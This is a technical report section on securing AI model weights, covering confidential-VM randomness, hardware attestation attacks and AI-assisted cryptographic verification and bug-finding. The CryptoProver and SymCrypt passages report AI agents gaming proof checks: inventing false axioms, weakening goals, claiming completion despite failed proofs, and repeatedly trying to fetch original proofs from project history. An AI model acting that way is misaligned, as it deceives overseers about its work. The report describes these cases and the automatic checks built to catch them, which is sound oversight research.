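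A theorem about AES-GCM holds whatever the key is, even all zeros, so something else has to make the key unpredictable. If a generator starts from one of only 2^32 possible seeds, it can produce at most 2^32 different first keys, even if each is 256 bits long. A program that tries a billion keys a second would find the right one in under five seconds.

A random number generator has a physical source of unpredictable bits and an algorithm that expands them into as many as a program needs. Galois's proof about the generator in s2n covers the algorithm, but no proof about code can show that the bits from the physical source are unpredictable. A processor model might specify only that the random-number instruction returns some 64-bit value, which would be true even if the instruction always returned 7. Statistical tests would detect a constant, but not the output of a well-designed generator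 whose seed an attacker knows. Confidence in the source has to come from its physical design and certification.

Generating random numbers needs particular care in confidential virtual machines. Each copy of a machine starts from the same image, so a seed stored there would be identical in every copy and known to anyone with the image. Software often gathers extra randomness from the timing of disks and networks, but an untrusted host can control that timing. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) lists randomness among the things developers must get right in Amazon's isolated virtual machines.

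AMD's secure processor uses a hardware generator on the chip to create the key that encrypts each virtual machine's memory. Asad and colleagues explain that two machines started from the same image therefore get different memory keys. Software inside the machine still has to generate its own keys safely. The most exposed of these is the short-lived key pair used to receive the data key in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. A host that could predict the private key could decrypt the key service's reply without breaking attestation.

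### Why a correct cipher needs isolation

AES-256 expands its 32-byte key into 15 round keys, the first two of which are the two halves of the original. Software normally keeps this expanded key in memory while it works, so anyone who can copy the right 32 bytes has the key, even if the cipher is implemented correctly. The s2n-bignum theorems guarantee the contents of memory when a routine finishes, provided nothing else interferes, but they do not cover who else can read that memory.

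Asad and colleagues note that a hypervisor normally has full access to a virtual machine's memory and registers, so whoever controls the hypervisor can extract keys or change running code. A model owner who does not use confidential computing therefore relies on the hypervisor to keep outsiders and the cloud provider's own staff away from the keys.

Amazon has shown that a company can prove isolation code correct and deploy it. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that it is available on every cloud server type that uses Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the models and proofs, which are checked in Isabelle, at about 330,000 lines, up from about 260,000 when Mulligan (2025) announced the work in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.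 They proved that a virtual machine's private data stays hidden from other virtual machines and that operations on one do not alter another's private state. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but not yet managing PCI devices, which a GPU would need. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

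Confidential virtual machines reduce the need to trust the hypervisor. AMD's chips combine memory encryption with a table that records which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page, and the hardware checks this table when anything tries to use a page. This protection depends on the chip and its firmware, and AMD has published only part of the firmware's source code.

### Attacks on the memory bus

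Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Sakurai identifies this as a major root cause of two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the ciphertext on every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this variation to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

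Deterministic memory encryption can leak secrets from constant-time code. Suppose a routine swaps two values only if a secret bit is 1. A constant-time version writes both values back either way, so its branches and memory addresses don't depend on the bit. But the ciphertext changes only if the routine swaps two different values, because writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the encrypted memory can therefore learn the bit. AMD's newest server chips hide the ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a probe on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used such a probe to extract signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a confidential virtual machine.

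The attack by Chuang and colleagues requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. A small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They attacked servers that had DDR5 memory, the current type, and either Intel fifth-generation Xeon or AMD Zen 5 processors.

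Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that certifies attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server, and could then sign TDX reports for programs that ran without protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. A key service that accepted any genuine, up-to-date processor would send the data key to an attacker who did this. The attacker could use a compromised server anywhere and would not need access to the owner's servers.

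Neither company plans to fix this in existing chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for the same reason. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine.

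Battering RAM is cheaper and works on the older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, which developed the device with the University of Birmingham, says it costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes checks like the one AMD introduced after BadRAM. The researchers say a switch then makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack affects Intel's SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP.

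According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace, and an attacker could get the necessary access through maintenance staff. A machine could therefore pass attestation legitimately, receive the data key, and then expose it. AMD again declines to offer a mitigation in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and Intel also considers the attack out of scope.

An owner who runs models only in well-guarded data centres can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to listed processors, as Chuang and colleagues recommend. The risk is much greater when a developer ships an encrypted model to a customer's own hardware, as NVIDIA's reference architecture allows. The encryption is then meant to keep out the customer, who has unlimited physical access to the hardware.

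### Forged reports without physical access

In 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that recovers the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. The attack uses only software, so locking the server room does not stop it. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a server's remote-management controller can provide. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with these powers. Shen and Qin tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors.

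AMD designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware. The chip holds a root secret S in its fuses. For firmware version v, it derives the signing key from

    S_v = S hashed (255 − v) times

Version 20 starts from S hashed 235 times. Hashing once more gives the value for version 19, but nobody can reverse a hash to get the value for version 21. An attacker who breaks version 20 can therefore pretend to run older firmware but not newer. Anyone who obtains S can compute the value for every version.

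Shen and Qin first loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the secure processor. They could then recover S because AMD had protected the fuses against reading but not properly against writing. With S, they could sign a report for any firmware version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware released since 2021. The attack does fail on a machine running the newer firmware, but the attacker can load an older version because the permanent start-up code in these chips accepts it. AMD argued that attestation would expose the old version, but it does not once the attacker has S. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that the second stage needed no action because it depended on the first, which used a known vulnerability.

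This answer is inadequate for key release, because an attacker who can forge the firmware version can pass any minimum-version check. A list of approved chips would exclude a thief's own Milan server, but not a listed server whose host the thief had taken over. The safest response is to refuse all Milan processors. AMD uses a separate root certificate for each processor family, so a key service can do this by removing the Milan certificate from its trusted list.

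Milan is also the AMD generation on which AWS-LC may still run its verified AES-GCM code. An owner who chose AMD processors to run the verified code would therefore get the generation with the weakest attestation.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked newer AMD chips by taking control of a server's hypervisor and boot firmware, neither of which SEV-SNP is supposed to trust. They changed how the chip routed data during start-up, so that the secure processor's entries never reached the table that records who owns each memory page. The host could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report.

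AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check in the secure processor's firmware and lists some Zen 5 products as affected. Its severity score of 5.9 counts only damage to integrity, although Schlüter and colleagues report that the attacker can also read memory, which is the concern for weights. AMD has released or scheduled firmware updates. Requiring a minimum firmware version should still work here, because Schlüter and colleagues did not extract the root secret. A key service should not send a data key to a server until the server has the update.

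## How is AI changing the cost of proofs and the discovery of flaws?

Most of the unverified software that model weights pass through lacks proofs because experts have needed months or years to write them. In 2026, AI agents began to write such proofs in days or hours. AI systems also became good at finding security flaws in unverified code, including the parsers, wrappers and certificate checks around verified ciphers.

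### Microsoft's verified Rust

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues have used Charon, Aeneas and Lean to verify about 16,700 lines of Rust code for it, with AI agents writing most of the proofs. The Lean files contain about 237,000 lines, or 14 for every line of Rust. About 125,000 of those lines are proofs that nobody has to read, and only about 2,800 are specifications of the standards and processor instructions.

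The agents first write a theorem for every function and leave the proofs blank. People review the main theorems before any proving starts. After that, an agent needs human approval to change a specification, an axiom or the code. These limits are necessary because, as Ho and colleagues report, models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal.

The team began without AI and took about six months to verify the number-theoretic transform, one component of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues decline to derive a productivity figure from this, because both the tools and the agents improved over that period. Work on later algorithms could also build on earlier proofs.

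The estimated cost is a few dollars per line of Rust, which implies tens of thousands of dollars for the whole project. This cost is probably still falling. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost about 60% less.

Much of the verified code is not yet in the product:

| Algorithm | Lines of Rust | Lines of core specification | Lines of proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
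| SHA-3 and SHAKE | 1,741 | 140 | 10,823 | Part of SymCrypt |
| ML-KEM | 2,349 | 308 | 25,389 | Part of SymCrypt |
| AES and AES-GCM | 3,194 | 205 | 21,815 | Core routines for SymCrypt; complete version experimental |
| SHA-2 | 1,297 | 224 | 6,297 | Experimental |
| HMAC and HKDF | 371 | 195 | 1,025 | Experimental |
| ML-DSA | 3,352 | 500 | 35,006 | Experimental |
| FrodoKEM | 1,337 | 347 | 15,532 | Experimental |
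| HPKE | 1,082 | 502 | 6,116 | Experimental |

SHA-3 and ML-KEM make up about a quarter of the verified Rust. A model's owner would have more use for AES-GCM, to encrypt the weights, and HPKE, to send the data key. The complete versions of both are experimental, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that their experimental code is ready for production.

The proofs exposed a bug in SymCrypt's implementation of SHAKE, a hash function that produces as much output as a caller wants. SHAKE keeps its state in 8-byte words, and a caller can collect the output over several calls. If a caller takes 3 bytes and then asks for 21 more, the second call should write the 5 bytes left in the first word at positions 0 to 4 of the output, and the next two words at positions 5 to 20. The faulty code wrote the two words at positions 0 to 15, which overwrote the 5 leftover bytes and left the last 5 positions holding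 whatever was already in the buffer.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both collect SHAKE output over several calls, so the bug could affect them. The agent could not complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's engineers found the bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations. The proofs had exposed an error in an ML-KEM runtime check, which an outside audit also caught. Good testing can therefore find some of the same bugs as proofs.

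Agents can also handle some difficult mathematics. ML-KEM fills an array by drawing pseudo-random numbers from SHAKE and keeping those below 3329, with no obvious limit on how many it must draw. Projects that use hax often leave such loops unproved. In less than an hour, an agent formalised a published argument to prove in 1,400 lines that SymCrypt's loop always ends. SHAKE repeatedly scrambles its state with a reversible function, so the state must eventually return to its starting value. That value contains 43 suitably aligned groups of three zero bytes, and each group supplies two acceptable numbers, so a few cycles would fill the array. Each cycle is astronomically long, but the theorem only requires the loop to end eventually.

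### CryptoProver's checks on its own agent

CryptoProver, which verified the portable ChaCha20 code in the RustCrypto project, has also produced a new proof of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography. According to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, published in August 2026, the run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. The developers of an earlier proof reported that it took three people five months of focused work.

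These figures measure different work. People gave CryptoProver the contracts for the library's public functions, a trusted library of mathematical facts with 48 axioms, and the order in which to work through the modules. The agent wrote the internal specifications and all the proofs. The researchers had also tuned the system on curve25519-dalek, so an unfamiliar library might take longer.

An early version relied on written instructions not to invent axioms or break other modules. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1 per cent of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs depended on axioms it had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. One axiom stated that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs worked in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. The only rule that software enforced,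 a ban on changing the specification, held through all 451 rounds.

CryptoProver now runs eight automatic checks. It saves a copy of the preconditions, postconditions and definitions before the agent starts, stores it where the agent can't access it, and later compares it byte for byte with the agent's version to catch a weakened specification. Other checks reject new axioms, commands that skip a proof, and changes to protected files or to the checking tools. It also re-verifies every edited file and rejects any round in which the agent retrieved source code from the project's history, where it might find the original proof.

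The fixed public contracts can protect internal specifications that the agent writes during the run, which the byte comparison cannot do. If the agent's specification of an internal function were too weak, the proof of a public function that depended on it would fail.

A run of the same model without CryptoProver's controls cost $1,117.17 and left five compiler errors and two failed proofs, although the model reported that it had finished. The model also tried 38 times to search the project's history, but the test environment blocked those attempts.

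For ChaCha20, people first wrote and checked a specification based on the published standard. An agent then completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proofs cover the cipher but not Poly1305, which computes the tag that a weight loader needs to detect tampering. Neither these proofs nor the one for curve25519-dalek covers timing leaks.

### What a proof checker cannot reject

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. But the checker will accept a correct proof of a specification that is too weak or that covers only callers who behave unrealistically.

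*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a library for lists. A contract for the function that adds an item might guarantee only that some valid list exists afterwards. The function satisfies this contract, but the contract gives no information about the list's length. It therefore can't be used to prove that it is safe to call the counting function, which requires the length to fit in an ordinary integer.

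Accord uses language models to write both contracts and proofs for C code. It found a mismatch between a contract and the code in openHiTLS, an open-source cryptographic library that implements the post-quantum signature standard SLH-DSA. Accord's contract for a function that stores random bytes required the caller to choose an algorithm first, but the C code did not enforce that order. A program could store an empty buffer and then choose an algorithm, which set the expected length to 16 bytes. A later function would then read 16 bytes from the empty buffer. A proof under Accord's contract could be valid and still not cover this program, because the program breaks the order the contract requires.

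The contract did show the required order, which led a human reviewer to the bug, and the library's developers fixed it. Human review took between about ten minutes and eight hours for each of the seven cases in the main evaluation.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem tried to avoid writing specifications altogether. The project starts from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers already use to test a library with random data. An agent proves that a harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. Anthropic and Theorem applied this method to 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

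Lim and colleagues wrote a small example library to show what such a proof can miss. One function copies the next part of a data stream into the caller's buffer, but it limits the copy to the length of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes that remain. The proof succeeds because the harness reads only once, from the start of the stream, where the two limits are equal. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end. A weight loader that reads a file in pieces would make the same pattern of calls.

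The fuzz harnesses used by OSS-Verify called an average of 22.1 per cent of the available functions in 29 real libraries. Lim and colleagues created new harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls and cover 89.3 per cent of the functions. These are harder to prove because a proof must cover sequences of any length, so the team released them as open challenges. The researchers left out OpenSSL and mbedTLS, which each have more than 2,000 functions, because people could not properly review a harness of that size.

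### Who found the flaws in AWS-LC?

AISLE, a security company that Cohere acquired in November 2026, used an AI system that analyses source code to find two of the four AWS-LC flaws disclosed in March: the certificate check that covered only the last signer and the timing leak in AES-CCM. AWS credits AISLE's researchers with helping on both. Amazon found the third, the bypassed signature check, while dealing with AISLE's reports. Rogers's *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* reports that the system identified 13 problems, eight in AWS-LC and five in s2n-tls. The fourth flaw, the revocation error, is not on AISLE's list.

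Rogers describes the analyser as autonomous but does not give its rate of false alarms. AISLE sells the system, though Amazon accepted the reported problems as valid and fixed them.

All eight AWS-LC problems were in code outside AWS's table of verified algorithms. Five of the six less serious ones could corrupt memory, read beyond a buffer or crash the program. A proof of crash-freedom like those of OSS-Verify could have ruled out these five if its harness made the relevant calls. The sixth could make the program try to allocate an enormous amount of memory when it read a malicious file. Such a proof would have missed the two problems that AWS classed as vulnerabilities, because the program kept running normally while it skipped a certificate check or leaked timing information.

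AISLE has had similar success with OpenSSL. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that the company found 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026, some in code dating from 1998. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that AISLE also found five of the seven that OpenSSL fixed in April. Anthropic independently found one of those five, an out-of-bounds read in AES assembly code for processors with AVX-512. AWS-LC's AES-GCM proof does not cover that library's AVX-512 code. Two organisations found the same flaw with AI, so an attacker with a similar model probably could too.

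### The backlog of fixes

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2 per cent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 candidates to the developers of 680 projects, sending nearly two-thirds of these reports without an outside review. The developers had fixed 629 of the reported vulnerabilities.

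By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and developers had fixed 97 (Openwall, 2026). In just over five months, the share fixed doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number still waiting for a fix tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In an update on the programme, Anthropic attributes the delay to the limited number of people who can check reports and then write and distribute fixes.

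These counts are imprecise, and they cover one company's programme and software of every kind. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November after the company removed duplicates. VulnCheck, a security firm, found that developers had sometimes released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw. But the trend extends beyond Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes some of a recent rise in published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations to easier discovery.

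Several flaws on Anthropic's public list are in cryptographic libraries, mostly in the code around the algorithms. One flaw in wolfSSL let an attacker forge certificates for any server. Another caused a wolfSSL interface to decrypt ChaCha20-Poly1305 data without checking the authentication tag. In a third, a 32-bit length counter wrapped around, which let an attacker forge authentication codes for messages larger than 4 GiB, and many weight files are larger than that. NSS, which uses verified algorithms from HACL\*, had room for 22 TLS extensions when there were 23, so it could write past the end of a buffer.

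### Cheaper proofs or cheaper bug-finding for glue code?

AI bug-finding works on existing code in any common language without a specification. Proof tools often do not cover glue code. Aeneas does not support raw pointers or concurrency, and Ho and colleagues did not verify the interface through which C programs call SymCrypt's Rust code. SymCrypt also detects processor features in C, and the Lean proofs assume the results are correct.

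Proofs may also reveal few new bugs in well-tested code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that automatically verified 11,970 functions against several kinds of memory error. The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find incorrect documentation and missing safety labels.

But a proof's guarantee is valuable, because finding some flaws doesn't show that none remain. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could let defenders prove vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch them. Category Labs, which verifies parts of the Monad blockchain, says its proof work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Galois sells verification services, and Category Labs' experience on one project is limited evidence, but the backlog of fixes supports Galois' argument.

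Glue code can also be short. The certificate validator Verdict relies on about 670 lines of it, and the verified part of Sandwich has about 1,500 lines. If the SymCrypt estimate of a few dollars per line carries over, proofs about programs of this size would cost a few thousand dollars.

If AI makes proofs easier, deciding what to prove may take more work than proving it. Unlike AES, a particular company's key broker has no published standard, so an engineer would have to write rules for it, such as "accept the message only if every signer's certificate is valid". That rule would have exposed the AWS-LC flaw. Language models can draft such rules. Cook and colleagues tried using them to turn programmers' safety comments into contracts, but people still had to review the results.

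Over the next few years, cheaper bug-finding will probably matter more than cheaper proofs for code that a model's owner takes from others, such as the Linux kernel, GPU drivers and TLS libraries. Most of this code has no specification to prove it against, and attackers can already use AI to search it for bugs. Cheaper proofs should matter more for the small programs that an owner writes to release keys and load weights, because a short list of rules can cover the mistakes most likely to leak the weights.

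Some of the work done for one method can be reused for the other. Lim and colleagues found further bugs by running ordinary tests with their new harnesses, even though nobody had yet proved the harnesses safe.

Frequent fixes also make key release harder to manage. Each patched image has a new measurement, which the owner must add to the key service's policy. The owner must also revoke the old measurement to prevent a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. A component whose proof rules out a whole class of bugs should need fewer of these updates.
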